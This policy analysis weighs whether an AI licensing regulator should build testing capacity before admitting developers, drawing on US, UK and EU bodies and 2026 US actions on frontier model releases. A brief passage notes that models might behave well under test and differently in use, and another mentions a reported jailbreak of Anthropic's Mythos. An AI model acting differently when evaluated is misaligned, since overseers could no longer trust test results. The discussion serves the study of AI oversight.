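# Should an AI regulator build its own capacity before it licenses new developers?

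## What is an AI licensing regime, and what must its regulator be able to do?

An AI licensing regime requires AI developers to get official permission, for themselves or for each model, before training, release, or both. Most proposals concern frontier developers, which are companies that train models at or near the current highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Airlines, drug makers, power stations and banks already work under such rules. The usual reason for licensing is that some harms are too large to leave to fines and lawsuits afterwards.

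An evaluation regime is a looser arrangement in which a public body or an approved private assessor tests models. The tester may or may not have the power to block a model, and participation may be voluntary or required by law. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers, is an example.

Either way, somebody has to do the examining, and governments have only recently started to hire for it. A government could build its regulator first and admit new developers once the staff are ready, or it could admit them early and have the staff learn on the job. The better order depends a good deal on what the work involves and on what happens to developers while they wait.

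### A licence for a company, or approval for a model

Regulators license a bank as a company, but a drug company needs a separate approval for each drug. AI proposals draw on both approaches. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that a government could license either the activity or the entity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) prefers to regulate the entity. Its proposal would use an organisation's characteristics to decide whether the rules apply to it, with a smaller role for rules on individual models.

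The regulator's workload depends on whether it licenses companies or approves individual models. Suppose five developers each release four models a year. If the regulator licenses companies, it conducts five large examinations at the start and then monitors the developers. If it approves models, it makes twenty decisions a year, or more if updates count as new models.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines model approval based on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator can refuse them, and the test data give the regulator a basis for refusing.

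Licences can also attach to different stages of development. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, separates three: assembling the computing cluster, training the model, and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A single licence could also set conditions for every stage. The campaign group ControlAI proposes licensing data centres above 10^17 calculations per second, as well as developers who build applications on an approved model, with automatic approval where the application adds no significant capability. Each additional licence adds work, and automatic approval is one way to limit it.

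### Where the proposal came from

Licensing became a prominent idea in US politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) describes his proposal as a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposes an agency that can grant and withdraw licences above a certain scale of capabilities, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. He also said he was thinking more of future systems than of the models available then. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) is softer because it refers to "licensing or registration requirements", and registration is a much weaker requirement than licensing.

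Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same senators that existing agencies could do much of the job. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more worried about whether any agency could do it. He told the witnesses that their companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with 24 authors, followed in July. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a licence to deploy frontier models and perhaps another to develop them, but only for the riskiest activities and only where other approaches look inadequate. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing was "warranted and feasible right now". They also disclosed that some co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and said it was healthy for readers to be suspicious for that reason.

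A well-known objection to AI licensing comes from Tom Wheeler's *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), which calls it impractical and anti-competitive. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million radio spectrum licences. He argues that a licence primarily serves to exclude others, and that in his experience licence holders grew rich and politically powerful under this protection while their duties to the public weakened. He considers licensing impractical because anyone can download and modify open models. He compares these models to pirate radio, and recalls shutting down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

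Safety licences are only partly comparable to spectrum licences. Radio frequencies are scarce, so the licensing body has to turn some applicants away, whereas a safety licence can in principle go to everyone who meets the standard. But if the regulator can examine only a few applicants a year, safety licences become scarce too, and Wheeler's complaint applies in full. His point about open models is harder to answer, because licensing the largest developers does nothing about less capable models already on the internet. However, his Brookings proposal has the same capacity problem, because the dedicated agency he wants to enforce standards for all AI would also need expert staff.

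### Examining a newcomer

Admission is the step that first brings a developer under a licensing or evaluation regime. The examiner must find out whether the company can safely hold a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to develop might require security good enough to prevent theft of the model, registers of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

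This is mostly inspection work. Smith wants in-house staff with backgrounds in machine learning, cybersecurity and computer engineering, and a regulator would also need lawyers and auditors. They need access to security plans, buildings and the engineers themselves, but not much computing power. They also need secure storage for their files, because a description of how a company guards its models could help someone steal them. Anderljung and colleagues advise regulators to collect only the information they clearly need and to share it with few people.

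The regulator needs legal powers to request information, inspect sites, order audits and refuse applicants, all of which financial supervisors ordinarily have. If licensing is compulsory, it also needs a way to find developers that never apply. Carpenter and Ezell think computing providers could help, since a frontier training run requires a very large data centre and is hard to hide from the data centre's owner.

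New developers probably cost more to examine than established companies. Banks and drug companies have compliance departments, partly because regulation forced them to set them up, and Carpenter and Ezell describe these departments as translators between the firm and the agency. A young AI company may have nobody in that role and less money to hire someone.

### Testing each new model

Testers mainly try to find out which dangerous capabilities a model has, such as the ability to help a user design a biological weapon, and whether it reliably does what its developer and users intend. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which experts attack the model and try to draw out behaviour it should not show.

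Anderljung and colleagues treat testing as something of an art, and ask for testers with long experience of the newest models. Testers also need access to the whole product as customers would use it, enough time and resources, a channel for reporting results to a regulator, and a quick way to examine later changes. Hurried, shallow tests are dangerous because they can give false assurance.

Being able to query a model may not be enough. Carpenter and Ezell point out that tests of behaviour can mislead, because the test questions may have been in the training data and because training might encourage a model to behave well under test and differently in use. One remedy is to study the model's internal workings, but many developers don't like to give the deeper access this takes, and a tester without legal powers can't require them to.

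A regulator needs computing power and secure facilities most when it tests models. Testers have to run a model many times and build their own tools, and only people who know nuclear secrets can judge whether a model has revealed one. This is partly why Smith considers the US Department of Energy, which has national laboratories and supercomputers, as a possible home for a licensing body. If the law requires approval, the regulator also needs the power to delay a release until the tests are done.

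Drug regulators have an easier job in one respect, because the company runs the trials and the agency reviews the results. They also have established ways to measure harms such as liver damage. AI has no agreed set of tests whose results a company could submit, so a government tester may have to run the experiments as well as judge them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers and found that measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions mostly still had to be built. The standard for passing is also hard to apply. One bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), refers to safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but Carpenter and Ezell say it is not known whether anyone can estimate the probability of such risks.

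The amount of testing is also hard to predict. A model's behaviour can change with further training or with the software a company builds around it, and someone has to decide when the changed system counts as new. Smith wants tests at intervals during training, again before deployment, and continuously afterwards.

### Supervising the developer between releases

Supervision is the continuing oversight of a developer after admission. Between releases, companies use unreleased models internally, thieves may try to steal them, and users find ways to get more out of older models. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information turns up.

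The regulator needs permanent staff who know each company, regular reports, and enough computing power to retest released models. Developers must be required to disclose serious accidents. Inspectors need continuing access to developers' premises and a secure way to receive reports. The regulator must also be able to fine developers and, in a licensing regime, withdraw their licences. At the 2023 hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked for a monitoring agency with authority to recall products.

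Banking suggests that licensing can require a large staff, and that much of the work can come after the licence is granted. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so an AI regulator need not aim for that number of examiners. Work due after approval can easily go undone, as it has with medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

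A regulator admits a company once but must supervise it for as long as it trains models, so each newcomer adds to the regulator's workload for years. Absorptive capacity is how many newcomers an institution can take in over a period while still doing its existing work properly. It depends on regulatory capacity, which covers everything the three jobs require: staff, methods, computing, access to models, secure facilities and legal powers that the regulator can use in practice. These are poor substitutes for one another. For example, even excellent testers can't test a model without access to it. A regulator with money can buy computing fairly quickly, but only a legislature can grant it legal powers.

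### Four possible orders

Under a capacity-first approach, the government hires staff, develops tests and gives the regulator the powers it needs before licensing developers. Anderljung and colleagues lean this way on enforcement. They warn that when officials know much less than the companies, enforcement weakens and the regulator may come to serve the industry (regulatory capture). Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops held in 2023, likewise found licences and compulsory tests hard to implement at that point, partly because agencies lacked capacity.

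Under an admission-first approach, developers come in early under light duties, and the regulator grows by dealing with them. Toner and Fist recommend starting with a registry of frontier models, to which developers would report the computing they used, their test results and their security practices. The office that ran it could be a "seed crystal" for a larger regulator. US drug regulation grew in roughly this way over several decades. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect and remove medicines already on sale, but not block them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell, who tell this history, concede that the worst AI risks might do damage that is hard to escape before the regulator has learned enough.

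A regulator can build its capacity and license developers at the same time, adding duties as its methods develop. Companies might first report whichever safety tests they already run, and officials would turn these into requirements over time. Toner and Fist favour this approach for testing.

A regulator can license developers in limited groups, admitting a few, learning from them, and then admitting more. Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented capabilities from a "thicker" one that includes models somewhat behind, and a regulator could start with the thin frontier and then extend licensing to the thicker one. Altman told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the small set of other leaders. The risk is that the first companies admitted may shape the tests that later ones have to pass.

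### Exclusion from the market and exclusion from scrutiny

People who argue about these orders can easily talk past each other, because "not yet admitted" means different things in different regimes.

The effect of a slow regulator depends on whether developers need a licence to operate. If they do, a developer that the regulator has no time to assess this year must wait. It loses sales, its customers lose a product, and its licensed competitors gain, but the public runs little risk from a model that nobody may release. If testing is voluntary, or covers only selected companies, the same developer can release its model with no outside examination. It loses little, and everybody else bears any risk. Building capacity before admitting anyone is therefore cautious under compulsory licensing, but under voluntary testing it leaves models unexamined for longer.

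Real licensing regimes can leave gaps. If developers need a licence only to release a model, an unlicensed company is kept out of the market but can still train a dangerous model, use it internally and have it stolen, without any official examining it. If a licence is compulsory only above a capability threshold, developers below the threshold go unexamined, a gap Brookings pointed out for open models.

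A voluntary scheme can come to work like a mandatory one. On 2 June 2026 the US government issued Executive Order 14409, under which developers may choose to give the government access to an unreleased model for up to thirty days. According to Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, within a few weeks officials had used the scheme to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. By August ARI (2026), an advocacy group with its own plan for federal rules, claimed that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, an officially voluntary system can shut a US developer out of the market without the developer knowing which test it failed.

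## How much capacity do governments have now?

In 2026 the US government held back some of the world's most capable AI models, though it had only a small office of its own to test them. The UK's testing body is much larger but cannot give developers orders. The EU has legal powers over developers and about 70 staff to exercise them.

The American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, though most people still know it as CAISI. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, including frontier models.

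| | CAISI (US) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan | About $80–90 million | Part of a Commission directorate's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Over 100 technical staff | Over 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models and require changes |
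| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Backed by law |
| Developers covered | Five known agreements | The major frontier developers | Reportedly over 30 |

### Why the figures disagree

Reports put CAISI's annual budget at $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund to spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The think tank IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million. That two-year period ended in September, so $10 million is the safer figure for what CAISI can count on each year.

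The published comparisons with Britain also differ less than they seem to. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) leaves the loan out and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. CAISI has $15 million with the loan and $10 million without it, so the two comparisons imply almost $90 million and about $80 million for UK AISI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* gives a third figure, £240 million. If that sum covers four years, as the British government's research settlement does, it comes to £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million.

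UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. DSIT also calls it the world's leading government body of its kind. The department is judging its own institute, but there is some outside support for its view. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI, though CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that were not made public.

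Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee in the US government at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

The EU AI Office's total staff includes people who don't enforce the rules on AI models. The European Commission told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission lists six units in the office, and several work on other things, such as robotics and health. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the model rules had 71 people in August 2026, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts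 in 2027. That would bring them to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

These people have powers that the other two bodies lack. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow the Commission to demand information from a developer, evaluate its model, and ask it to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, with fines for refusal. The trade outlet Forkast reports that the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 developers on 29 August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Forkast's count is less reliable than an official one, but if it is about right, the two units have between two and three people for each developer.

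Governments can struggle to hire AI experts even when they have funding. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in industry, and that he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty". When the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff, it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

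Staff also need testing methods, which lag behind the models. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Older tests of an agent that books flights, for example, would check only whether it booked the right flight. An agent can pass such a test despite making a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would notice only by reading through every step.

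### $20 million or $100 million?

In May 2026, IFP estimated that a limited CAISI, able to run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. For $84 million, CAISI could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. Of that larger sum, $24.6 million would go to building tests and standards, and $13.7 million to running the tests and monitoring the field. IFP expects a good test to last for years, so engineers who have finished building tests can move on to running them. This seems optimistic, because a test stops being informative once every new model passes it.

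The larger of IFP's estimates resembles the British budget because IFP compared its estimates with staffing at UK AISI. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's share of total government spending, but the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the government. More importantly, IFP costed an office for testing and advice. A licensing authority would also have to examine companies, inspect their security and defend its refusals in court, and the $84 million covers none of that work.

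Congress has been discussing much smaller sums. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill on 25 June. The $20 million is less than both the cost of IFP's limited version and the $27 million the White House requested for fiscal 2027.

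Obernolte doesn't think the $20 million in his own bill is enough either. He told the July hearing that the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year". News reports give two different reasons for the lower figure, and both may be true. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources blame a procedural rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI.

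If H.R. 9363 passes, it will permit the spending, but a separate appropriations act has to supply the money. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

### How the US came to control releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the US government was not ready. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. CAISI should have been at the centre of the response, but the White House had just removed its director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he took the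 job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

In May CAISI announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It already had agreements to examine major models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, so the announcement brought the total to five developers. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials ordered its removal. Neither that story nor Transformer reports that the agreements themselves ended.

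Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on 2 June. It places the voluntary review of up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", and so before public release. The government helps to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology could fall outside it.

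The order does not mention CAISI, although it directs the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out further gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the government might define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

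The following week, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Some people in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. CAISI kept testing models, but outside researchers could no longer read its new findings.

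On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the scramble of the previous 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the finding. Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

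Lawyers dispute whether Commerce had the authority to impose the restrictions. The government relied on export law, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. According to Bharath Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days, but Mythos came back only for a small group of approved cyber defenders. Sexton (2026) notes in *Check Before Launch* that officials explained neither why they lifted the restrictions nor what had made the model safe.

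OpenAI was next. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Altman publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. That month, Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. Burns's successor at CAISI resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In September, the administration agreed to a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. In October, Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Stan's *Super Intelligence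 Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force told AI companies to report incidents.

By November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department. On 3 December the administration and the companies in the accord agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal controls, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies and their auditors are to do the monitoring under these commitments, which state no role for CAISI.

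### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now effectively controls model releases. The think tank, which generally sides with Democrats, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but says officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. It sees the Anthropic order as a threat to every other developer, and notes that OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later.

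Reddy describes pressures that would push developers to take part even without a threat. Since the NSA's test is classified, a developer can learn whether the scheme covers its model only by approaching the government. Taking part can also give a developer an advantage over its competitors, since the government helps to choose the early partners. Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to ignore the scheme after what happened in June, even though nobody enforces it.

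The administration says that it has created no such system. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep the US ahead in AI. When the Wall Street Journal asked about the quarrel over CAISI, a White House spokeswoman described a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. The Anthropic order itself can also be reasonably defended, because a government that believes a dangerous model is loose may have to act before it has a proper procedure. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

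The critics seem right about the effect. OpenAI said in its announcement that it limited the launch at the government's request, and it waited for approval before going further. In a working licensing regime, however, a developer can look up the rules on which models need permission, what it has to show and where to appeal. In this case the framework is secret, and nobody outside knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

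Without rules, it is also hard to tell whether officials treat developers equally. Sexton considers OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 similar in capability to Fable 5, yet it faced no comparable order. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic. A more mundane possible explanation is that nobody called the Treasury about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak. Sexton says the government had not systematically compared the two models.

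### Blocking a model without assessing it

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the shutdown, and its head held technical meetings with the company and administration officials during the earlier response to Mythos. But Transformer finds little sign that the test results influenced the June decision. It describes presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competing over the decision, which the Commerce Department signed. Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, and CAISI may have had more influence than they saw.

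In June, officials blocked a model without waiting for testers to assess it. The block took only one letter from a department with a plausible claim to legal authority. Assessing a model requires a team, a set of tests and access to the model, which are slow to assemble, so a government can start blocking models years before it can assess them. A plan to build capacity first only works if officials wait for the testers.

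More money for CAISI would not have fixed this, because nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on its findings. Rasser treats testing and the authority to act as separate problems. He argues that a government with a tester but no legal authority uses emergency tools that don't fit, while one with the authority but no credible tester imposes restrictions that no confirmed finding supports. He wants Congress to create the tester and the authority at the same time, and to make emergency orders lapse unless the government justifies them in writing by a deadline.

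UK AISI has no legal authority either, so a less interested government could ignore it. It has avoided what happened to CAISI so far because British officials choose to listen to it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the national cyber security agency.

Supporters of having CAISI report to the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money, and the British example gives them some support. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes. UK AISI is close to the prime minister but still publishes research that outsiders can check, whereas CAISI's recent findings are available only to the officials who might want to change them.

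## Why build the regulator first?

When an agency approves an AI model, hospitals, banks and other governments assume that someone independent has examined it. If the agency has no testers, its staff can only read the developer's test report. The approval then makes people trust the model more without adding any evidence about it. This false assurance is the main reason to build a regulator before asking it to approve anything.

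Even an honest developer can miss flaws in its own models. A regulator that relied on companies' own testing might never have heard of the vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in recent OpenAI and Anthropic models.

An agency without its own tests also finds it hard to refuse a licence. A developer can challenge a refusal in court, where the agency's only evidence would come from the developer's application. Officials will probably approve any application that is thorough and well written, which favours companies with large compliance departments. They may also act on a tip, as the Commerce Department seems to have done with Anthropic in June.

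However, a company that registers a model or reports an accident gets no certificate of safety. The danger of false assurance is therefore a much stronger reason to delay approvals than to delay registration or reporting. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for federal rules. She thinks Congress could introduce public reports on safety soonest, because developers already publish them and California and the EU have formats to copy. Whistleblower protection would also be fairly easy, since Congress could base it on older laws on corporate fraud. Her main worry about the reports is that developers would write their own and decide what to black out, so she suggests that they file an unredacted copy with a regulator in confidence.

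### Tests written by the companies under test

A new agency that needs methods quickly will probably borrow them from developers, since few others have any. For example, a developer might offer the agency its own test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, along with the score it considers dangerous. If the agency adopts both, the developer in effect decides which of its models are dangerous, whatever the law says. Khan considers this the most lasting influence that companies could gain under OpenAI's proposals, more lasting than the wording of the law.

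Borrowed testing methods are hard to replace. Once an agency has approved several models with a test, replacing it means admitting that some approvals may have been wrong. Developers will also have designed their own checks around the old test. In the US, an agency that wants to change a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and give its reasons. Khan defends this procedure because it helps protect the agency from industry pressure, but it could also keep a poor test in use for years.

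She accepts that an agency can't do without the companies, which employ most of the experts. She wants the agency to publish its methods, have independent researchers validate them, and keep the final say over them. Without these protections, she argues, a prestigious agency would lend the government's credibility to whatever the companies prefer, and a more modest body would do less damage. Staff hired from developers would need to be barred from working on their former employers' models and to wait before going back.

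Building capacity first gives outsiders time to find the faults in a test before any approval depends on it. It doesn't prevent capture by itself, because the agency will recruit from the same few companies whichever it does first, and it needs their models to practise on.

### OpenAI's staged plan

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint that Khan reviewed, proposes building CAISI's capacity first. OpenAI wants Congress to begin by making CAISI permanent, funding it, and having its director report to a cabinet-level official. CAISI would get flexible hiring powers like those used for the CHIPS for America semiconductor programme. Other agencies would lend it staff and share data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it could run tests on classified computers.

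Under OpenAI's proposal, compulsory testing before release would start only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and only for the most capable models. CAISI could then recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually, and to get the staff, money and legal powers needed for each one.

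OpenAI doesn't define "sufficient" or say who would decide whether CAISI had met that standard. Congress controls the budget and could delay the compulsory stage indefinitely by never funding it. The $20 million a year in the House bill is far below what the bill's sponsor thinks CAISI needs. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer that wanted to avoid testing would have a reason to lobby against CAISI's funding, though OpenAI itself has lobbied for more.

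Khan argues that the duties OpenAI lists have to be carried out in order, and that the list leaves out most of the early steps. Developers can't hire certified auditors until somebody certifies the auditors, which requires standards. The standards require ways to measure the risks, and nobody has agreed on how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. She expects this work to take years.

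Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could come much faster, because Congress only has to pass an act. If it did so before CAISI could run the tests, the state laws would be gone and the federal system wouldn't yet work. California's SB 53 is already in force with its own definitions and penalties, so developers would be released from real obligations. OpenAI says pre-emption should come with the federal framework "in place", but Khan worries that Congress may pass the framework long before anyone can carry it out. A bill could remove most of the danger by keeping state laws in force until compulsory testing has begun.

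A cybersecurity law that Congress passed in 2022 suggests how long the wait could be. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. OpenAI's blueprint would likewise require developers to report "critical safety incidents" without defining the term.

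Khan also doubts that CAISI could build all its capacity at once. OpenAI wants it to test models, write standards, certify outside assessors, coordinate with other agencies and governments, and develop measures of self-improvement. All of this would draw on the same few experts, and she says new agencies commonly disappoint when they try to learn several unfamiliar skills together. If she is right, CAISI would also need to take on these tasks in some order, though she doesn't propose a complete one.

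Much of the harm from a slow start could fall on smaller developers. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. The government needs no new powers for this, since it controls its own purchases. But if CAISI could test only the largest developers' models at first, agencies could buy only from those developers. Khan makes the related point that a start-up would have to get through compulsory audits and tests just as it reached the frontier. Whether these audits and tests protect incumbents depends on where Congress sets the threshold for them and who pays.

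### An evaluator that never becomes a regulator

A government could also build capacity in a body that will never license anyone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended this when the British government was drafting an AI bill. The institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, wrote the paper with people from industry, universities and civil society. The paper called for a narrow first bill to build regulatory capacity and improve the science of testing. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, would become legally independent but would not regulate.

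The participants thought developers cooperated with the institute because they trusted it as a technical body, and that it would lose this trust if it became a regulator. They compared it to the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which also has no regulatory powers. Existing regulators would use the institute's methods and some of its findings. The participants thought a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary, but reported disagreement over whether to create it soon or leave it to a later bill. Ministers might hold interim powers.

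The paper also recommended that the first bill leave out developers with few resources, partly because the government had too little capacity to oversee such a widespread technology. This is a rare case of limited capacity determining who the rules cover.

Separating the tester from the regulator reduces the danger of false assurance, because the tester doesn't approve anything. But the separation doesn't settle who acts on a bad result, and officials can ignore the tester, as they may have done with CAISI in June. A tester that depends on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass them, since they could stop cooperating.

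The Tony Blair Institute also relied on a judgement that is now out of date. It considered the cyber, biological and national-security risks of frontier models in 2024 limited, and concluded that they did not yet justify restrictions. Less than two years later, Mythos led the US government to call in the heads of banks. The division of funding is another difficulty. By the institute's own figures, the British government had allocated £400 million to the evaluator until the end of the decade and £10 million to start building AI skills at existing regulators. If that pattern continued, most of the expertise would be in the evaluator, which, unlike the regulators, could not give orders.

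### Phone companies and power stations

Economists have studied a similar question in countries that sold off state monopolies. In the early 1990s many Western advisers urged Eastern European governments to privatise quickly, on the assumption that market institutions would develop once firms were in private hands. Critics wanted regulators and competition in place first. The advisers' assumption resembles the hope that an AI regulator will learn its job by licensing developers.

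*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 1999) examined telephone services in 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. Privatising the state phone company was associated with fewer phone lines per person and less capacity to connect new customers. Where the country also had an independent regulator, privatisation was associated with more connection capacity. This suggests that having a regulator matters, but not that it has to be set up before privatisation.

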